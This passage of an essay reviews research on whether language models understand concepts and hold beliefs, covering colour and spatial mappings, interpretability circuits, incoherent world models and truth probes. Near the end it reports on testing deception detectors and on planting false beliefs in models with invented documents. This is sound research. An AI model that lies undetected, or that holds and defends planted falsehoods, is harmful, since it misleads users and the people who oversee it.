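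Abdou and colleagues put each colour name into hundreds of simple sentences of the form "I have a red skirt" and recorded the activations of three text-only models. They then checked whether the pairs of colours that were most similar in the activations were also most similar in the human colour space. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for no relationship and −1 for complete disagreement. Two of the models, BERT and ELECTRA, scored 0.24 and 0.23 at their best layers. When the researchers shuffled the colours among the names, the correlation was no longer significant.

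So the models had picked up something about how colours look. But a τ of 0.24 means the two spaces agree on about 62 percent of comparisons, when chance would give 50. An older program that stores one fixed list of numbers per word did almost as well, at 0.23. The agreement also came mostly from broad groupings. BERT put violet near purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive and black, but it didn't consistently get the order of colours within a group right. We couldn't use structure this coarse to work out which of two neighbouring colours is violet and which is purple.

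Abdou and colleagues also trained a linear map from the models' representations to the colour space. It explained around three quarters more of the variation than the same method did when they scrambled the colours, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. They represented each colour sample by averaging the representations of its names, and neighbouring samples share names. With only 18 names, a linear map could learn the typical colour of each one even if the names were arranged at random in the model. That would explain why simple word counts scored nearly as well on this test.

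The modest result fits research, cited by Abdou and colleagues, in which people blind from birth showed a good understanding of which colours are similar. Language evidently conveys some of the structure of colour to people who have never seen it.

### Directions on a grid

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, asked whether a model given part of a mapping could use its concepts to work out the rest. They drew small "worlds" in text, as grids of 0s with a single 1. A grid with the 1 in the top right-hand corner, for example, was labelled "northeast". The prompt contained labelled examples of some directions, such as north, east and northeast, and the model had to label grids showing the others. For colours, the prompt paired names with RGB codes, the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen. These pairs covered the main colours and many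 shades in one region of colour space, and the test used colours outside that region.

GPT-3 might have seen tables of colour codes during training, so Patel and Pavlick added two controls. In rotated worlds, they rotated the whole arrangement, so "north" might label a 1 on the right-hand side and "east" a 1 at the bottom. The relations among the words still held, but memorised labels would be wrong. In random worlds, they assigned words to positions at random, which destroyed the relations. The table gives the percentage of GPT-3's first answers that were correct for words missing from the prompt.

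| Type of word | Ordinary world | Rotated worlds | Random world | Guessing among words of that type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (*left*, *top* and so on) | 28 | 27 | 13 | 16 |
| Compass directions | 30 | 29 | 8 | 13 |
| Colours | 23 | 21 | 11 | under 1 |

The article's text reports more than 40 percent accuracy for colours, but its table gives 23 percent. The scoring was also lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". The smaller GPT-2 models did no better than guessing on the spatial and compass words.

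Goldstein and Levinstein say that GPT-3 had a strong grasp of the cardinal directions. Its score of 30 percent hardly shows that, although the correct answer was among its top three 60 percent of the time. The better evidence is that GPT-3 did as well in rotated worlds as in the ordinary one, and much worse in random worlds. It evidently used the relations among the words to infer the missing directions from the examples.

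But the success in rotated worlds also illustrates the permutation problem. Eight equally spaced compass points can be rearranged in 16 ways that preserve the angle between every pair, made up of eight rotations (including the one that moves nothing) and eight mirror images. Once the prompt shows where north is, only two are left, and once it shows east as well, only one. The examples attached the pattern to the grid, and GPT-3 used whichever attachment they gave it. In ordinary English, "north" has other connections that break the symmetry, for instance to polar bears, but a grid of 0s has no such connections.

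### Matching without examples

More recent studies have tried to find a mapping without any examples. Piantadosi and Hill cited work that aligned words across languages this way, but Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* that such work typically relied on the languages having overlapping vocabularies. They tried the harder task of translating between the internal codes of different models, using whole passages of text.

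The researchers worked with embedding models, which turn a passage into a single list of numbers, or embedding. They embedded a million passages with one model and a million different passages with another, then trained a translator on the two sets. The translator had to produce output that another network couldn't distinguish from the second model's own embeddings. It also had to preserve the relations among embeddings and recover each original embedding when translating it to the other model and back. For one pair of models, dropping either of these last two requirements cut the accuracy from 91 percent to zero.

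Jha and colleagues then tested the translator on batches of 8,192 new passages. Depending on the pair of models, 82 to 100 percent of translated embeddings were closer to the second model's embedding of the same passage than to its embedding of any other passage in the batch. Random guessing would pick the right passage about 0.01 percent of the time. The method was less reliable on text further from its training data, such as medical records, where accuracy ranged from 1 to 100 percent. Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several runs.

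This result is a good answer to Fodor and Lepore's doubts about similarity, because the translator used the overall pattern to find which parts of the two systems corresponded, with no shared items to line them up. It is weaker evidence about reference, because both models had learned from human text and might agree only because they capture the same patterns in how people write. When one of the models was CLIP, which learned from images as well as captions, accuracy ranged from zero to 72 percent.

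Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, matched words directly with pictures. They took ten categories, such as cats, dogs and airplanes, and computed the average representation of each category's pictures in an image model and of its descriptions in a language model. This gave them two tables of distances, one for pictures and one for words, and they looked for the pairing that made the tables agree best:

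minimise Σ l(Xᵢⱼ, Y_π(i)π(j)) over all rearrangements π

Here X holds the distances between pictures, Y holds the distances between words, and l measures how much two distances differ. This is the same puzzle as the three towns, but with ten items and about 3.6 million possible arrangements. Using DINOv2, an image model trained without any text, the method matched 80 percent of the categories correctly on one set of images and 100 percent on another, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

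The matches were fragile. In one comparison, two search methods that found a good pairing instead of the best one got only 34 and 38 percent of the categories right. Accuracy also fell as the number of categories grew. For these larger tests, Schnaus and colleagues chose categories whose pictures and words were already well aligned, which required knowing the right answers. They acknowledge that symmetries can make a match ambiguous, and that a concept like freedom of speech may have no counterpart among pictures.

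### From a match to reference

When such a search succeeds, it shows that the structure was enough to find the mapping, but not that the words already referred to the things in the pictures. Schnaus and colleagues chose what to match the words with and which distances to compare, which ruled out Newman's trick. They also did the matching themselves. The language model didn't use the result, and its internal states didn't change.

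Suppose a sailor finds a sheet of paper with an outline that matches the coast of Corsica, bay by bay. She can use it to navigate, but whether it is a map *of* Corsica depends on where it came from. If it is a coffee stain, it isn't a map of anything, however well it matches. But a coffee stain would hardly ever match so well, so the match is strong evidence that somebody drew the outline from Corsica or from another map of it.

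A close match between a model's word representations and pictures is evidence of the same kind. The distances between "cat", "dog" and "airplane" resemble the distances between the pictures because the people who wrote the training text had seen cats, dogs and airplanes. Structural evidence can therefore support a claim about the causal history of the representations, which might help determine what they refer to.

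It also gives a two-factor theorist part of an answer to Fodor and Lepore. If a system learned about cats from people who knew cats, its concept's inner role and causal connection to cats have the same source. It would therefore be surprising to find a mismatch as extreme as a concept with an inner role suited to prime numbers but a causal connection to water. The same inner role can still go with different causal connections in cases like Twin Earth, where two liquids leave exactly the same traces in what people write.

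## Whether models have the organised internal structure that understanding requires

A student can memorise every date in a history of the French Revolution without understanding the Revolution. Her representations refer to the right events, but she doesn't see how one event led to another. Many philosophers think that understanding consists largely in grasping such connections. If they are right, whether a model understands depends on how its internal states are related to one another, as well as on whether they are about the world.

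In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) apply this idea to language models. They distinguish conceptual understanding, understanding of the state of the world, and understanding of principles, and match each with a mechanism researchers have found inside models.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. A text may mention the Golden Gate Bridge by name, describe it as San Francisco's most famous landmark, or discuss it in Japanese. On this account, a model has a concept of the bridge if it uses one internal representation for all these mentions. That representation is a feature, which most researchers in the field take to be a direction in the space of a layer's activations. The further the activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the model represents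 the bridge.

A layer can apparently hold more features than it has numbers, because the directions that represent the features only need to be nearly perpendicular. If two directions are 88 degrees apart, activating one fully also activates the other by cos 88°, or about 3.5 percent. This overlap makes features hard to find, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a very large collection.

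In 2024 Templeton and colleagues used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to descriptions in several languages and to pictures, and its strongest activations occurred only when the bridge was present. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature can affect the output, but such an extreme setting is weaker evidence of what the feature does in ordinary conversation. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge a dispute over whether sparse autoencoders find the features a model really uses.

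Understanding of the state of the world adds facts about how things happen to be connected, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco. Much of the mechanism lies in the multilayer perceptrons, blocks of simple units that follow the attention step in each layer. When the bridge feature is active, the weights in such a block can activate further features for "in San Francisco" and "opened in 1937". Researchers who intervened on these blocks found that the blocks supply most of the factual information a model recalls. For facts that change, Beckmann and Queloz point to Othello-GPT, which updates its representation of the board after every move. One could still ask whether a link between the bridge and San Francisco represents that the bridge is in the city or only that the two go together.

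Understanding a principle means grasping a rule that unifies many facts and extends to new ones. In a language model, the mechanism is a circuit, a group of parts that carry out a reusable computation. A simple circuit completes repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned Michael Jordan and "Michael" comes up again, one part of the circuit has already marked "Jordan" as the word that followed "Michael", and another part finds the mark and makes "Jordan" more likely as the next word. This circuit is a general procedure, since it works equally well on random tokens, but Beckmann and Queloz don't think it embodies a principle that connects facts. Their main example of a circuit that does comes from arithmetic.

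### Adding numbers on a circle

Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network on clock arithmetic, or modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed limit called the modulus. With a modulus of 12, for example, 5 + 9 equals 2. They used a modulus of 113 and showed the network sums with their answers, but did not give it the rule.

Beckmann and Queloz explain that the network turned the numbers into angles. With a modulus of 12, each step is a twelfth of a full turn, or 30 degrees, so 5 becomes 150 degrees and 9 becomes 270 degrees. These add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, and 60 degrees is the position of 2. The network doesn't need to subtract 12, because a full turn leads back to the same place.

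The network represents each angle by two coordinates, its cosine and its sine, and combines them by multiplying and adding:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b

For 5 and 9, this gives:

cos(150° + 270°) = (−0.87 × 0) − (0.5 × −1) = 0.5

sin(150° + 270°) = (0.5 × 0) + (−0.87 × −1) = 0.87

The point with these coordinates lies at 60 degrees, so the answer is 2.

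The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score, cos(a + b − c), which is highest when *c* is at the right position. But the neighbouring answers score almost as well, at 0.87 with a modulus of 12 and 0.998 with a modulus of 113. The network separates them by making the same calculation on several circles at once, each with a different step size. The table shows how this would work for 5 + 9 with three circles, though the real network used five.

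| Possible answer | Steps of 30° | Steps of 60° | Steps of 90° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.37 |
| 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Both 6 and 8 get a perfect score on one circle, but only 2 gets a perfect score on all three.

The network learned this method only after memorising the answers to its training problems. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums jumped to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this kind of late jump "grokking". To explain the jump, Nanda and colleagues took copies of the network from different points in training and switched off either the circle method or everything else. They found that the circle method had formed before the jump, and that accuracy on new sums became perfect only as the network lost the answers it had memorised.

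The jump also depended on weight decay, a penalty for large weights. A general method needs smaller weights overall than a long list of separate answers, so the penalty favoured the general method. Networks trained without any such pressure towards simplicity did not show the jump.

A network can evidently replace memorised answers with a rule, but Beckmann and Queloz also argue that the circuit meets the main conditions philosophers have proposed for explanatory understanding. This second claim is harder to accept, because a clock also adds five hours to nine o'clock by rotation, and nobody thinks it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that a clockmaker built the principle into the clock, whereas the network learned it. But the network can't use the principle for anything else, such as finding the mistake in somebody else's sum.

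The model also can't learn a new principle once training ends. Beckmann and Queloz call this fixed kind of understanding "crystallized" and contrast it with "fluid" understanding, the ability to work out an unfamiliar principle on the spot. Their test case for fluid understanding is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, and they report that these are typically harder for language models than for people. Newer models do much better on them, so the puzzles are no longer good evidence that models can't find new rules, though we can't tell from a high score how a model found them.

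### Many methods at once

A network that only adds can use a single method, but large models seem to use many. Beckmann and Queloz attribute this to the models' huge capacity and to training that does little to limit how many methods a model acquires. They call the result a "motley mix" of mechanisms, which run in parallel and jointly produce the output.

When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the total at around 92, another calculates that it ends in 5, and another that its last two digits are 95. When the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" make every sport more likely, while the name makes basketball more likely and other sports less likely. Some of the mechanisms are general, and others are shallow shortcuts or stored passages of training text. Beckmann and Queloz compare the model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly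 in expertise and mostly work in isolation.

They cite a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues that supports this picture. The researchers distinguished weights that matter for many inputs from specialised weights that matter for only a few. When they removed the specialised weights, the model reproduced less of its training text and got worse at answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically. Memorised material and general methods therefore seem to be at least partly separate within a model.

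Beckmann and Queloz accept that people use shortcuts too, but they think people can also notice when a shortcut is misleading them and override it, and that people try to explain more and more with fewer principles. A model has little central control of this kind, so a poor mechanism can outweigh a good one. In research on syllogisms, mechanisms that responded to an argument's content outweighed a circuit that followed its logical form. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as "all vegetations are institutions".

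Syllogisms don't separate models from people very well, because people also tend to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias. Even when asked to judge only the logic, people manage to ignore the content only some of the time.

### A street map that does not hold together

If a model can succeed by combining partial methods, good answers on familiar tasks won't show whether it has a single coherent picture of its subject. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They represented Manhattan as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and used records of taxi rides to generate routes through it. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and then directions such as "east" and "north". They trained models from scratch to predict the next direction.

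The training data contained three kinds of route: shortest routes, shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and random walks. On the usual tests, nearly 100 percent of every model's predicted turns were possible, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from its activations more than 90 percent of the time. For new pairs of starting points and destinations, the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 percent of the time.

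Vafa and colleagues use a simplified version of Connect Four to explain why such results can mislead. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game will make a legal move more than 99 percent of the time, because columns are hardly ever full. One has to look at longer sequences of moves to discover that the program does not track the board.

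Their own tests compare pairs of routes. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same directions are possible afterwards, so a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. The compression score measures how often it does. If the routes lead to different places, some continuations are possible after only one of them. Distinction recall is the share of these differences that the model detects, and distinction precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct. A perfect map scores 1 on all three measures.

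| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The drawing contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To test whether a few errors could have caused this, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model made them. The map they drew from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

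The incoherence made it hard for the shortest-route model to recover from detours, whereas a driver with a reasonable map would have found another way. When the researchers replaced 1 percent of the model's turns with random legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 percent. With 10 percent replaced, it fell to 8 percent.

The random-walk model failed the compression test half the time and produced an absurd map, but 99 percent of its routes were valid when 1 percent of the turns were replaced, and 74 percent were valid when three quarters were replaced. The compression test is strict, because a model fails on a pair of routes if even one continuation has a probability above 1 percent after one route but not after the other. A low score therefore proves that a model's map is imperfect, but not that it is useless. The comparison also suggests that the training routes were part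 of the problem, because a model trained only on efficient routes learns little about what to do after a wrong turn.

Othello-GPT showed the same pattern. Both versions had passed the earlier tests, but the one trained on championship games did badly on the new ones, while the one trained on computer-generated games did well. Vafa and colleagues also gave existing language models puzzles about the seating of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it treated the sets as equivalent only about a fifth of the time. According to the paper's text, no model scored above 0.40 on this measure, but its table lists 0.53 for Qwen 1.5.

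These language models are now old. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reused the Manhattan data but trained a new model on the shortest routes. Training the model to predict several directions at once raised its compression score but slightly lowered its distinction precision, because the model sometimes merged places it should have kept apart. A further change to the training raised compression again without lowering precision. Some of the incoherence therefore comes from how a model is trained, and developers can reduce it. The study doesn't show how coherent the world models of current chatbots are.

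In 2025 Vafa and a partly different group published a related test in physics, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a model on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces acting on the planets. This should have been easy if the model had already learned Newtonian mechanics, but the forces it predicted didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation. The formulas that best fitted its predictions also differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

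The model's failure to predict forces is good evidence that it hadn't found the simple law behind the orbits. But one can predict orbits without that law. Kepler described the planets' paths accurately decades before Newton explained them, and he surely understood something about how planets move. The model may have understood even less than Kepler did, but we can't tell that from its failure to predict forces.

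### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Maps and orbits have exact rules, which makes a model's mistakes about them easy to identify, but most concepts have no such rules. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to test understanding of ordinary concepts, based on how exams work for people.

An exam asks only a few of the possible questions about a subject. According to Mancoridis and colleagues, that is enough because people misunderstand things in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and get every example wrong in the same way. Let f* be the correct way of sorting examples of a concept, and F the set of all the ways in which people actually sort them. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if nobody can answer all of it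 correctly without having the concept:

if f ∈ F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

If a model sorts examples in a way that isn't in F, it could answer every question in S correctly and still go wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress visitors.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, using a definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The researchers then asked them to recognise, produce and edit examples of the concepts they had defined correctly. The models failed 40 percent of the producing tasks and 40 percent of the editing tasks. For recognising examples, the paper reports a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing. Guessing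 would get 50 percent of the answers wrong, so the models got about 28 percent wrong. In one case GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people also learn definitions they can't apply, as students do before exams. It also criticises the study for lacking a human comparison group, and argues that doubling the error rate makes the results look worse than they are. The post's writer halves all the figures to compensate, although according to the paper only those for recognising examples were doubled. The writer still thinks that people who could define the concepts would probably fail less than 20 or 30 percent of the time.

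The missing comparison matters a great deal, because the study's main claim is that models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure how often people make them. They did find that when the keystone also included several correct answers about examples, the models' results on further questions improved only modestly. That is some evidence that the problem isn't just using a definition as the keystone.

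They also tested whether the models' answers were consistent. They asked a model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time. This is harder to explain as a memorised definition, since both answers involve applying the concept. But o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before answering, contradicted themselves only about 2 percent of the time.

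Models that were more consistent on this task were not always more consistent on others. In another test, the models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded the answers. DeepSeek-R1's grades conflicted with its answers more often than those of DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason in writing first. Mancoridis and colleagues treat each conflict as a sign that the model misunderstood the concept, either when it answered or when it graded. However, a model could also have misread a question or made an arithmetic mistake. All the models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so its figures are a poor guide to how often current ones fail.

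### Whether a patchwork counts against understanding

Goldstein and Levinstein reject the claim that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what language models do. The modular addition study clearly shows that networks can do more than memorise, and even the incoherent taxi models planned routes they had never seen. More plausibly, models combine general methods with shallow ones, and the question is whether a system that works this way can understand anything.

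Human understanding is also a patchwork. Students who can state Newton's laws often predict the path of a falling object wrongly. People's mental maps also contain impossible arrangements. In 1978 the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found that people tend to place Reno, Nevada, east of San Diego, California, because Nevada lies mostly east of California. Reno is actually further west. We wouldn't conclude that these people have no understanding of American geography, so we shouldn't conclude from a few impossible streets that a model has no understanding of Manhattan. Cappelen and Dever would call that inference a performance–existence fallacy.

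Using several methods at once isn't a defect in itself either. An accountant adding two numbers in her head may estimate the total and work out the last digit separately, much as Claude does. If the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, she knows the answer is probably 95. She also understands addition well enough to know why the two results should agree.

A conflict between methods does count against understanding when nothing resolves it in favour of the better one. A traveller can correct her belief about Reno by looking at an atlas, and the correction will affect the directions she gives afterwards. The shortest-route model had no comparable way to recover when a detour took it off its usual paths. GPT-4o wrote lines that didn't rhyme even though it could detect that they didn't. In both cases the model had useful information that didn't guide what it did.

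On this view, a model can understand some subjects and not others, and can understand a subject well enough for one task but not for another. It also makes sense to ask for stronger evidence from a model than from a person. A correct definition from a student rules out many misunderstandings because we know roughly how students go wrong, and we know much less about how models do. Researchers could look for questions on which a shortcut and a general method give different answers, and use causal interventions to see which one determines the output. If the general method usually does, including on unfamiliar questions, the shortcut counts against understanding no more than the accountant's habit of estimating does.

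## Whether models hold internal states that work as beliefs

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, and it answers no. To answer, the model had to process the claim that Sydney is the capital, and some pattern in its activations probably represented that claim. But representing a claim doesn't mean believing it, since people also have to understand a statement before they can reject it.

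Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that knowing which concepts are active in a model isn't enough to know what it believes. If researchers find that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active, they don't know whether the model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when they know which proposition it represents, they may not know the model's attitude to it. A system that assesses loans might represent that banks often refuse people from a certain group. It could believe that this happens, suppose it for the sake of argument, or have it as a goal. Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes. According to representationalism about belief, a state's causal role makes it a belief rather than a supposition or a goal.

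Someone who believes that Canberra is Australia's capital will address a letter for the prime minister to Canberra and reject claims that conflict with her belief. If she only supposes it, she may draw the same conclusions while the supposition lasts, but she will address the letter according to what she believes.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for this difference in an internal tag. They think it makes sense to attribute beliefs to a model if it tags claims as true or false, perhaps with some degree of confidence, and uses those tags to determine its output. They accept that many theories of belief require no such tag. They look at internal states because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't transfer well to models.

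Economists can pay a person according to how accurate her stated confidence turns out to be. If she gives a claim probability x, she receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Someone who is 70 percent confident can expect 79 cents if she says so, but only 70 cents if she claims to be certain, so she does best by reporting her actual confidence. A chatbot can't receive the money, and nobody knows whether it would care about it.

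### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state works as a belief. Each comes in degrees.

| Standard | What it requires | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model marks claims correctly on subjects where it should know the answer | Read the marks for settled facts, such as whether penguins can fly |
| Coherence | The marks fit together logically and don't depend on wording | Compare "A is to the left of B" with "B is to the right of A" and "A is not to the left of B" |
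| Uniformity | The same kind of state marks truth on every subject | Train a probe on statements about cities and try it on statements about plants |
| Use | The marks help to determine the output, in the way beliefs would | Change a mark from true to false and see whether the answers get worse as predicted |

Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy among their requirements, even though a false belief is still a belief, because true beliefs should help explain why models perform well. They also compare interpreting a model to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one has to begin by assuming that she is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, because developers could in principle train a model only on falsehoods, but whether a belief is reasonable is much harder to test than whether it is true.

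Uniformity is also partly a practical requirement. If a model represented truth one way for cities and another way for plants, researchers would struggle to read its beliefs on a new subject. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that such a model would still have beliefs in some sense. Failing the use requirement would do more damage to the case for belief, because a representation that never affected what the model did could hardly count as a belief.

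To illustrate the test for use, they imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. It chooses the umbrella. Researchers would then shift its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" in the direction that represents falsity. If the model now chose the newspaper, it was probably relying on that belief. But a belief's effect depends on the model's goals, which also makes it hard to infer beliefs from behaviour. A model's representation of grammatical number is easier to test, because it should affect the verb in the same way whatever the model's goals are.

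### The search for a mark of truth

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on a model's activations to tell true sentences from false ones, and the probes achieved high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann then noticed that the test sentences included no negations, such as "Penguins cannot fly". When they tested the probes on negated versions of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, depending on the layer and the training method. That is close to the 50 percent that guessing would get if half the sentences were true. The probes failed even when they had been trained on other negated sentences.

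A probe could produce this pattern without detecting truth if it had learned only whether the things mentioned in a sentence usually go together. It would correctly label "Penguins can fly" as false, because penguins and flying don't usually go together, but it would also label "Penguins cannot fly" as false for the same reason. Azaria and Mitchell's probes may not have learned this, but the possibility makes high accuracy on one kind of sentence weak evidence of a belief state.

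Collin Burns and colleagues had tried another approach in 2022, which didn't require anyone to label the sentences as true or false. They trained a probe to give each claim and its negation probabilities that add up to one:

P(claim) + P(negation) = 1

The method rewards a probe when the probabilities it assigns to a statement and its negation add up to one. A probe could satisfy this condition by answering 50 percent every time, so the method also rewards confident answers. The condition has the advantage of applying even to questions nobody can answer. We don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "not even" should still add up to one.

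But the condition is too weak to pick out belief. If a probe satisfies it, so does a probe that gives the opposite answer every time. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many other properties satisfy it too, including truth in a merely possible world. In a world where Sydney is the capital of Australia, "Sydney is the capital" is true and its negation is false, so a probe that tracked truth in that world would be perfectly consistent. In their earlier experiments, the method also gave unreliable results when they rephrased sentences using negation.

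Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested for use as well as accuracy in 2023. They averaged a model's activations for true statements and for false ones, and took the line between the two averages as a candidate direction of truth. They then moved the model's activations along this line while asking it whether various statements were true. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that if such changes systematically make the model's answers worse, the model was probably using the direction to represent truth. But the direction seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. One of Marks and Tegmark's explanations was that the model represented truth separately for different types of statement, which would count against uniformity.

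Even a probe that worked on every kind of sentence might detect what is true, or what most people accept, rather than what the model believes. To tell these apart, researchers need cases where the model believes something false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a related problem in testing lie detectors, which requires examples of a model saying something it believes is false. Researchers often create these examples with a prompt that encourages the model to contradict what it says elsewhere. But the prompt may change the model's belief, in which case the answer is honest and the detector should not flag it.

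### Implanting false facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models believe falsehoods. They used 24 made-up claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and worked mostly with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They tried three methods of implanting each claim. The first was a persuasive prompt, chosen from 20 that another model had written. The second edited the weights associated with particular facts. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model further on 40,000 invented articles, textbooks and other documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

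The researchers measured how deeply the model believed a claim in three ways:

- **Generality**, or whether the model applied the claim where it was only indirectly relevant. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, for example, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness**, or whether it kept to the claim under challenge. They told it that its training had included something false and asked what it really believed. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns of conversation.
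- **Internal representations**, or whether its activations for the claim resembled its activations for true statements.

Editing the weights worked poorly throughout, often implanting one consequence of a claim without the rest. Prompted models applied the claim widely but often abandoned it when challenged. Training on documents worked better, and most of the claims it implanted survived the challenges. Some models tried to convince Claude that it was mistaken. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, longer reasoning made hardly any difference. In one case the model noted that 350°F was the common advice and still chose 450°F.

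The models applied the implanted claims widely, which is good evidence that the claims affected more than a few set phrases. But the invented documents described a world in which the claim was true, including some of its implications, so a model might have learned some of the indirect consequences from the documents instead of inferring them. This explanation is less likely for the smart oven code, since writing code is very different from continuing an article. The scoring could also have made the beliefs look firmer than they were, because the researchers left out answers that didn't clearly favour either version.

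The training's success depended on how plausible the claim was. The claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law contradicts basic physics, in which gravity weakens with the square of the distance. A model trained to believe the false law used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong, it identified the law as false. This inconsistency clearly fails Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard.

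Slocum and colleagues used two kinds of probe. They trained the standard probe on general knowledge, and it worked well on other sets of simple true and false statements. They then gave it pairs of statements, each made up of an implanted false claim and the fact it replaced. For most claims implanted by prompts or documents, the probe classified the false claim as true and the fact as false, so it was not simply detecting which statements were true.

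For the stricter probe, the researchers searched for any single direction that separates implanted falsehoods from true statements. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each subject. The table shows the results for claims implanted by documents.

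| Kind of false claim | Example | Strict probe |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's original training data end | Indonesia gave up its bid to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Missed all of them |
| An earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Missed three of five |
| A technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Detected them |
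| An obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Detected them |

Detecting a claim in this way doesn't show that the model disbelieved it. The invented documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe seemed to respond partly to how normal a statement was. Including true claims implanted by the same method should have reduced this problem, but may not have removed it.

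The claims implanted by prompts are harder to interpret. They passed the standard probe, yet models often dropped them under pressure. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the model had known the claims were false. Smith and colleagues suggest that the prompt may instead have changed what the model believed for the length of the conversation. Similarly, someone who reads in a letter that a meeting has moved believes it until she learns that the letter was forged. Robustness is useful to measure, but it shows how firmly a model holds a claim, and a belief that survives an argument is not always more genuine. A model that insists on 450°F despite good objections may simply be worse at revising its beliefs.

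### A log of a model's thoughts

These studies test one claim at a time, which researchers have to choose in advance. Chalmers proposes a more ambitious goal called thought logging, which would record an AI system's most important propositional attitudes as they change. The log for a chess program might list the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. An ideal log would also give the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms behind it.

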